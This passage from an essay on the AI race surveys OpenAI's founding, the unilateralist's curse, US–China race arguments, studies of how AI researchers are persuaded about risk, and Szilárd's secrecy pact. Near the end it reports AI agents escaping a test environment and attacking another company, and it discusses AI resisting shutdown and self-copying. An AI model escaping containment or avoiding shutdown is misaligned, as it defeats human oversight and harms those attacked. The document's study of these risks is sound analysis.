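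OpenAI felt the pressure on the day it was announced, 11 December 2015. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits huge counteroffers, and he asked Musk's permission to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months, to show that OpenAI was serious. He told a colleague that unless OpenAI hired the world's best people, it would "get whipped by Deepmind".

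OpenAI closed its team for aligning superintelligence in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the team never got the 20% of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised it.

A leader might also use its position to keep others out, which could slow the race. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small model, about as capable as the company's GPT-3, before Stability or another company did. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the email on his weblog. Altman wrote that the release would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Fewer rivals can mean more safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But any company that wanted to protect its lead would do the same, so the email is weak evidence of caution.

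### Did the warnings recruit the builders?

Some people draw the harsher conclusion that the campaign to warn the world about AGI created the companies now racing to build it. Their best evidence is a post from 3 February 2023, reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), in which Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He added that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind to raise money when hardly anyone considered AGI respectable, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

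Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Digital Wala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling. The creation of OpenAI had dismayed Yudkowsky, who said on a podcast shortly after the post that he had cried alone at night over it. He had also publicly criticised Altman and his peers two months before the post, so Altman had a motive to needle him.

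Even so, Altman knows first-hand why he started OpenAI. He begins his email of May 2015 by asking whether anyone can stop AI, which suggests he had already heard the case against building it. But he doesn't mention Yudkowsky, and the only reason he gives for acting is Google. Altman was an outsider to DeepMind's funding, but the founders' introduction to Thiel supports his claim about it. Nobody could establish that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else.

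Some of this might have happened without the warnings. By 2015 the largest technology companies already wanted AI badly, and they had not needed a warning about superintelligence to start hiring. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, gave Musk some examples of salaries. Facebook had verbally offered one recruit about $1.25 million a year, and Google was paying another researcher $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares. If OpenAI had never existed, most of its researchers would presumably have done similar work elsewhere.

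The best evidence that people worried about AI sped up its development comes from Anthropic's own account. Several of its founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently more capable. In 2019 they worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data. Partly because of those results, they then led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Researchers at Google had invented the design that GPT-3 used, so someone else might have scaled it up soon afterwards. Nobody knows how much longer that would have taken, but if it was a year, the world lost a year, which is the length of delay that Grace considered very valuable.

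The recruits may also have been better than the people they displaced. An email of April 2016 in the same archive quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, calling Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". Without DeepMind and OpenAI, the leading developers might have been companies whose heads agreed with Zuckerberg. The warnings probably brought AGI somewhat closer and also put people who worried more about it in charge of developing it. Whether that was good on balance depends on the figures in the table above and on whether those people stay worried.

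The founders had learned that AGI was possible and dangerous and might come soon, but not that waiting could work. Altman rejected that possibility in one line, and Anthropic treated it as something to wish for. A persuader who talks only about the danger therefore leaves out the point these listeners disagreed with. The earlier warning about prizes applies here too, since a technology that could end the world also sounds worth controlling.

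### The most optimistic developer decides

The founders may have been right to build, but there is a general reason to distrust the judgement of whoever goes ahead first. Suppose several developers can each build AGI alone, and each must judge whether it is safe enough. If one decides that it is, that developer can go ahead even if all the others refuse. The most optimistic developer therefore decides for everyone, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits or missed a danger. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues fear that it will apply to AGI, because even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

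The curse does not require anyone to be reckless. Suppose that building AGI now would be a mistake, and that each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of thinking otherwise. With n developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

If each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging the danger, the chance that at least one will go ahead is 10 per cent with one developer, 41 per cent with five and 88 per cent with 20. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the projects had no realistic prospect of building AGI. But if all 72 could have built it, and each had only a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the danger, the chance that at least one would go ahead would still have been about even.

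The remedy is for developers to act on the group's judgement instead of their own. If at least three of five had to agree, the chance of a mistaken decision to build would fall from 41 per cent to under 1 per cent. Without a vote, a developer can still ask why others with the same ability and information have declined to build. If it can't point to something the others don't know, it is probably the outlier.

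Real developers' errors are not independent, since they read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance that anyone went ahead would be only 10 per cent, but a vote would not help. The curse is therefore worst for developers who judge separately and can't compare their conclusions.

With so many projects, someone probably will build AGI too early, as Altman assumed in 2015, and that supports the founders' case. But the number of projects also gives reason to doubt the founders' judgement that they would be more careful. Of the many people who wonder whether they would build AGI more carefully than the existing companies, those most confident in their own caution start companies. Even if none of them were more careful, the ones who went ahead would sincerely believe they were. As Tan's model showed, that belief gives a developer an extra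 reason to hurry.

### Getting there before China

The same argument has a national version, in which the careful developer is a democracy and the careless one is China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind it: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's safety depends on who gains that advantage, and that some other country is already racing or soon will be.

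Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series reportedly read in Washington's policy circles. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also argued that a race could serve safety, because a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it when necessary to spend time on alignment, then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

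This works when the more careful developer has a lead. Suppose the United States could build AGI in five years and China in six. The United States could then spend nearly a year making its system safe and still finish first.

| What happens | US could finish in | China would finish in | Lead to spend on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hurries | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year |
| Only the US hurries | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
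| Both hurry | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| The US does not hurry but delays China | 5 years | 7 years | 2 years |

If only the United States hurries, its lead doubles to two years, but AGI still has to arrive within six years, so the country gains no time overall. It does gain an extra year with a nearly finished system to study, which helps if safety research depends on having one. If China hurries too, the lead returns to one year, and the total time for safety research falls from six years to five. Only delaying China adds to the total, as long as China does not respond by trying harder.

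Amodei relies heavily on the last method. He wants a coalition of democracies to share advanced chips and chip-making equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. Members would also coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would.

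American policymakers have mostly described AI development as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Companies have also used this language. OpenAI argued that restrictions on using copyrighted material would harm the country's chances against China, and when it published more of its founding emails it called American leadership in AI "critical".

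Katzke and Futerman consider such a race extremely dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they add that it could undermine the democracy it was meant to protect, because whoever controlled a superintelligence inside the United States might no longer need voters, courts or Congress.

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues question several steps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan requires China to do nothing while the United States approaches a decisive advantage. The United States would then have to frighten the Chinese government into accepting its safety regime, or else disarm and overthrow it with tolerable losses. War may be unlikely while the technology looks harmless, but Rendall and colleagues think the danger would grow if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a flashpoint.

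The plan also requires a government that would use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which moved early in 2025 to dismiss the government's probationary employees, including most of the federal staff working on AI. Rendall and colleagues also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

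A country can improve safety without winning the race or trusting its rivals by giving away what it learns about alignment. It has a reason to do so, because no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that this reverses the unilateralist's curse, because a single country that solves the problem can solve it for everyone. However, a method that makes a model reliably obedient may also make it more useful, so a country that shares the method may also be giving its rival a more useful model.

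### Is China racing to AGI?

Rendall and colleagues find little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy or controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public the Chinese government is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to get there first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance through superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

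Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which gains if the government fears China more than it fears AI. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. Some of the people warning about China probably believe what they say. The industry's interest is a reason to ask for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the warnings false.

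Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report with the headline that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Chinese companies can also pursue AGI without a national plan. A secret government project would leave few public traces, so the evidence is better at ruling out an open national mobilisation than a hidden one.

American behaviour is inconsistent too. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A country that believed its survival depended on reaching AGI first would hardly let its companies sell such chips to its rival. But if China becomes convinced that the United States is racing, it may start racing too, and the fourth assumption would then be true because Americans had acted on it.

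The two governments have at least begun to discuss the subject. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. The United States said both sides had agreed to the name, but China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day.

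A government that was secretly racing could also agree to talks, so the announcement is weak evidence about China's plans. The incident channel could be useful whether or not China is racing. If one country's AI system escaped control and attacked computers in the other, a quick and credible explanation might keep the victim from treating the attack as an act of war.

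## What has changed AI researchers' minds

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic already believed AGI was dangerous, but most AI researchers start out less convinced. People trying to persuade them may want them to agree that the risk is real, to support more safety research, or to change their own work, and a researcher can easily do one without the others. People began trying to persuade researchers by argument around 2010, and since 2022 several people have measured the results.

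### Two AGI researchers who refused

In 2010 Ben Goertzel was leading OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. The Singularity Institute had helped to pay for OpenCog, and he had held the title of director of research there. When he wrote about his work on his blog, people influenced by the Institute replied that they hoped OpenCog would fail before it killed everybody. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust".

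*The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) is a long reply to the claim that anyone who makes progress toward AGI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity. Goertzel had never seen a clear argument for this claim, so he put one together from conversations. The argument starts from the premise that a mind picked at random from all possible ones is unlikely to be friendly to people. It adds that human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that has them only roughly right may soon lose all respect for them. Once an AI is capable enough, it may also improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it, which Goertzel calls a hard takeoff. The argument concludes that humans will probably not survive a takeoff unless the AI's design was provably safe from the beginning.

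Goertzel found the point about random minds plausible but doubted the rest. Human values have changed throughout history, and he thought they were fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, since a proof needs a mathematically exact goal and nobody can define "safety" exactly.

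He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, though he worried more about malicious people misusing early systems. But he also thought AGI might save some of the people dying every day, and he did not believe that humanity would ever halt technology voluntarily. He proposed building simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics through experiments, which the Institute's supporters thought too dangerous to run. He thought humanity should wait for the results before deciding whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies.

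In April 2012 Muehlhauser tried to persuade Pei Wang of Temple University, who edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang 2012) begins with six statements that Goertzel had already accepted, including that AGI was likely this century, that it was a potential existential risk, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Wang accepted them too, though his agreement depended on what "AGI" meant. Muehlhauser then suggested that the world should speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research, which Wang said was wrong.

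He gave four reasons. First, the suggestion assumed a speculative kind of AGI that he thought nobody would ever build. Second, only research could show which kind of AGI was possible, and banning research because of imaginary risks did as much damage as risky research. Third, an intelligent system's goals would change with its experience, so its safety would depend mainly on its education rather than its design, just as no parent can arrange to have a baby who will never become a criminal. Fourth, the Institute's plan for a "friendly AI" had serious conceptual problems.

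Muehlhauser replied that his own definition of AGI was broad enough to include Wang's. He argued that an advanced AI would try to keep its final goals, because keeping them would make it more likely to achieve them. He said many safety problems, such as working out what people want, could be studied without an AGI, but conceded that friendly AI looked impossible for the moment. He also asked whether Wang's faith in more research extended to research on making bird flu deadlier. Wang didn't address the comparison. He answered that nobody had the evidence or the arguments to ask others to slow down, and that researchers would learn to educate AGIs by interacting with "baby AGIs". After two weeks he ended the exchange, saying that further attempts to convince each other would be a poor use of their time.

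A reader of the dialogue noticed a gap in Wang's case. If an AGI resembles a child whose upbringing nobody can guarantee, that may be a reason not to fund safety proofs, but it isn't a reason to keep funding capabilities research. But Wang was right that education would matter. Developers today shape an AI system's behaviour much more through training than through proofs about its goals.

### The complaint about outsiders

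Both men also doubted that the Institute was qualified to give advice. Goertzel said that one of his theoretical designs, which was far too slow to build, came closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public. Wang told Muehlhauser that people with the wrong idea of how to build an AGI were very unlikely to know how to make one safe. He said that AGI researchers had ignored Yudkowsky's approach rather than bother to criticise it.

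Commenters in online discussions from 2012 were blunter. One told the Institute's supporters that a typical person would see "a modern day version of a doomsday cult", and advised them to publish recognised work on AI. Another wrote that physicists would not listen if Yudkowsky warned of disasters from particle accelerators, because he had published so little physics.

Publishing AI research to gain credibility also speeds up AI. One participant preferred to ask mainstream researchers who already took the danger seriously to vouch for the argument. He also suggested steering promising young researchers toward other careers and hiring convinced ones to work in secret. Another participant objected that secret progress was the most dangerous kind.

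A busy researcher who cannot check every warning has some reason to rely on credentials, even though they do not make an argument true. The objection that people who warn about AGI lack credentials is much weaker now that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, give the same warning. Even in 2012, outsiders sometimes persuaded researchers in private. One had explained a related danger to a neuroscientist, who thought about it for a while, agreed, and then co-wrote a paper with him that touched on it.

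### What an hour's conversation achieves

The 2012 outreach proposal relied partly on conversations like that one. Vael Gates tested the method on a larger scale by interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Gates approached interviewees by cold email, paid them, and talked with each for 40 to 60 minutes, according to the introduction to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*.

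Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to keep people from switching them off. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. Those who disagreed often expected ordinary development to solve the problem or testing to catch it. Some pointed out that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another either.

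Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers again, and 82 replied. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates 2022) reports that 51 per cent of them (about 42 people) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent (about 12) said it had led them to do something new at work.

These figures are impressive for one conversation with a stranger, but they are probably too high. The researchers judged the effect themselves and were answering someone who had paid them. Gates did not compare them with similar researchers who had not been interviewed, and a "new action" might be very small. The release of ChatGPT cannot explain the answers, because it came some months later.

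None of the researchers who did something new had said during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, which Gates found strange. This may be partly because Gates tended to skip that question with anyone who had rejected the arguments, so only 55 people answered it. Thirteen of them were potentially interested, but almost all of these wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. The others said that the problem was not theirs to solve, that they would need to see it in existing systems, or that they were too far from the frontier to help. Some interviewees assumed that governments or the leading companies were already handling it.

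By this measure, one-to-one outreach takes little time. The interviews took between 65 and 97 hours in total, or roughly five to eight hours of conversation for each person who then did something new. The 2011 estimate put the cost of convincing one researcher at about $3,300, but in that model a convinced researcher builds AGI safely, which is much more than taking some new action at work.

Gates also looked for ways to predict whom a conversation would affect, and found almost none. Neither a researcher's sympathy for the arguments nor when they expected AGI predicted a lasting effect. The best predictor was whether researchers said, when asked at the end, that they had changed their mind. Researchers at higher-ranked universities and those with more citations were more sympathetic to the arguments. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to reach the leaders of the field, but Gates tested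 many such relationships without correcting for the likelihood that some would appear by chance.

### Texts that researchers like, and texts that move them

Written material can reach more people than interviews can. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (Gates and Burns, 2022) tested several introductions to AI safety on 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers. They rated a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt highest and essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith lowest, though people already worried about AI admire those essays. Many of the researchers disliked philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear, and wanted empirical evidence.

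Readers of the results pointed out that people may like a text because they can agree with it without changing what they do. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, while Cotra and Carlsmith address it directly. One reader guessed that a typical researcher would finish Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before. Gates agreed that the texts differed in content as well as presentation. One of the materials, a recording of Gates's own talk, did well, but participants could easily tell that Gates was running the survey.

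In the same discussion, one commenter suggested starting with uncontroversial material so that researchers would be more open to the argument about extinction some months later. Another was alarmed because the technique works equally well for false claims. The first replied that he would not mind if his opponents used it on him, and that he had never proposed saying anything untrue. Researchers who later felt manipulated might well be harder to persuade the next time, as Goertzel was after a campaign that was not at all subtle.

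Severin Field measured changes of opinion directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage chosen at random, then rated the statements again. The passage was a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or, for comparison, a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI.

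Russell's passage was the most popular, but none of the passages clearly changed anyone's opinion. Agreement shifted slightly toward concern, but the shift was small enough that it could have been chance. One reader complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending the line on a graph into the future. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Less than five minutes of reading is also a weak test of a book-length argument.

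Field suspects that ignorance explains much of the disagreement. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

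But the relationship is usually weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also found that respondents' beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. A new fact about shutdown will do little to change the mind of someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software.

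### Eight weeks of debate

If short texts fail to persuade because they are short, a longer exchange should be more persuasive. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. For eight weeks they read, discussed the question online and by video, and looked for the specific points that explained their disagreement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical concerned participant 31.

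Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Each group moved by a fifth of its starting estimate, but the gap between them narrowed by five points almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The debate was not always the cause. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

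Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both sides also thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, with the median sceptic giving it a 90 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

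Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and only two were experts in a relevant field, so the result is better evidence about careful generalists than about AI researchers. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, later described the study as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration.

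Theoretical arguments generally failed to persuade the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would. One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. To show how much the most informative questions could matter, the Institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and considers some warning sign 20 per cent likely. If the sign appears, the sceptic's estimate rises to about 3.4 per cent, and if not, the estimate falls to about 0.4 per cent. Even the rise, though large for the sceptic, would leave a wide gap between the two sides.

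Persuaders may not need to resolve disagreements about the probability of catastrophe to win support for precautions. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

### Agreeing without changing anything

Large surveys show that many researchers already accept that there is some risk. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similar, and 10 per cent on one of the four wordings of the question. The respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but most wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The results of its latest survey, run in 2024, are titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

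Critics attribute some of this concern to the survey questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers for the probability of extinction suggests the idea to them. AI Impacts answers that four different wordings produced similar results, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the last page. The completion rate addresses the charge that worried people were more likely to finish, but the similar results don't settle the first objection, because all four wordings mention outcomes like extinction.

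UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that avoided this by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Their answers did not centre on extinction. Both results can be right, since someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The open question is probably the better guide for a persuader, because people are more likely to act on worries they raise unprompted.

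Field's survey shows that people who agree with concerns about AI safety may be committing themselves to little. About 77 per cent of respondents said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43 per cent also said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

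We have good evidence that many researchers accept there is some risk and support more safety research, but little evidence on whether they change what they do. Of these studies, only Gates's follow-up included a question about that, and we can't tell from its dozen positive answers whether anyone gave up capabilities research.

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, discussed how to bridge this gap in *On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He distinguished between extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures use rules or rewards to get researchers to build beneficial AI whether or not they want to, while intrinsic measures make them want to. Most earlier proposals were extrinsic. Baum argued that intrinsic measures matter at least as much, partly because researchers' attitudes can determine whether rules and rewards succeed. Gates's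 interviews suggest that the two work best together. Several researchers were willing in principle but wanted a well-defined problem close to their own skills, and money for such problems would help them more than another argument about extinction.

### What the systems themselves did

Goertzel, Wang, many of Gates's interviewees and the sceptical forecasters all asked for evidence from real systems. Those systems now exist, and they seem to have changed opinions faster than argument did. Nobody has recorded a shift after a conversation or an essay like the one between two AI Impacts surveys of researchers. In 2022, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, respondents put the date at 2047.

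That shift was in predicted dates, not in estimates of danger. But Gates found that researchers rarely worry about AI risk unless they think AGI will happen, so impressive systems remove one of the main reasons for ignoring the argument. Such systems do not always increase concern, however. The concerned forecasters would have become less worried if several more years had passed without an AI showing the abilities that METR tests for.

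Events in 2026 made that kind of reassurance harder to give. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment and attacked another AI company. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions this alongside a report in which more than 270 experts saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless developers add more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction, so the figure cannot be compared with AI Impacts' 5 per cent.

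The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. About 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 8 per cent found it not at all plausible. Even so, nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most thought the greatest dangers came from how people use it. Because the sample was small, these figures have a margin of sampling error of almost ten points either way.

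People who were already worried have become more so. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about extinction, Paul Christiano, who has worked on alignment for more than a decade, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Christiano had accepted the argument long before, but he now thought less time was left.

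The behaviour of AI systems has probably done more than argument to change researchers' minds, at least about how soon the danger might arrive. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody followed the same researchers from 2022 to 2026 and asked what had changed their views. The two influences are also hard to separate, because years of argument gave researchers a way to interpret what they later saw. The sceptical forecasters wanted demonstrations that would confirm existing theories, and without those theories an AI that avoided shutdown might have looked like an ordinary software fault.

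Demonstrations also come late, when developers have already built a system capable of producing one and persuaders have less time to use the conviction it creates. But a demonstration can also persuade people indirectly. For both groups in the forecasting study, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. If researchers in general are like this, a few respected sceptics who publicly changed their minds could persuade many colleagues whom neither an essay nor an incident had reached.

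## Scientists who gave up or delayed dangerous research

Many AI researchers continue their work while accepting that it carries some risk, but scientists in other fields have sometimes stopped. In 2012 the Singularity Institute was studying such scientists to learn what makes them worried enough to act, and lukeprog named three. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. The biochemist Paul Berg joined a voluntary halt to some early genetic engineering experiments. Michael Michaud resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, partly because he thought contacting aliens might be dangerous.

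By 2015, the Institute had become MIRI and published detailed results. It was now asking whether people can prepare successfully for a new danger that is hard to assess and may be years away. Katja Grace, then a research assistant there, wrote two reports. One was about the 1975 Asilomar conference, where Berg and other biologists decided how to resume the experiments they had halted. The other was about the physicist Leó Szilárd, who foresaw nuclear weapons and tried to keep the discoveries behind them from Germany. *New report* (2015), MIRI's announcement of the Szilárd study, warns that nobody had separately vetted the study's conclusions.

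The known cases may make restraint look rarer than it is, because a scientist who tells no one about a dangerous discovery leaves no record of it.

### Szilárd and the secrecy pact

In 1933 Szilárd wondered whether a nuclear chain reaction could release the energy inside atoms. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of his early versions, and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money. Szilárd had expected little enthusiasm, writing that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

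*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Weart, reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews. In January 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms could split. If each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the subject secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 per cent, which he called remote. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that a 10 per cent chance is not remote if people may die of it.

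On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same question. He said that physicists might have to stop publishing and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own experiments but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so Joliot's team assumed that Szilárd had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

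Fermi and Szilárd had found the same thing, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and another refugee physicist, Edward Teller, then urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

On 31 March Szilárd and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a definite proposal. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would hold them until it was safe to publish. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival team in Washington. Niels Bohr, the most eminent of those approached, doubted that the work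 could be kept secret but went along.

Joliot replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because American newspapers had already reported the Washington team's results. Szilárd explained that those results concerned a different, harmless effect. Joliot said he would publish anyway.

Joliot's colleagues later remembered several reasons. He believed in open science and doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. His team expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and might lose the money to develop it if others published first. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight.

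Nearly everyone else had accepted the pact, but Joliot's refusal led Columbia's head of physics to decide that secrecy was hopeless. The Americans released their papers after holding them for less than a month. Joliot's next paper, published on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, alerted their governments.

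Szilárd tried again in 1940. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper. Turner didn't realise that the paper described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilárd also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon would work well in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but kept the measurement secret when his head of department asked him to. Szilárd also suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, who would lose the most by not publishing.

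In June two physicists at Berkeley published part of what Turner had held back, because they had not seen its connection to fission. Other scientists protested, and Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of physicists read every paper on fission before publication and hold back the sensitive ones, which would eventually appear with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American scientists published on fission, without government help. By then Germany was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

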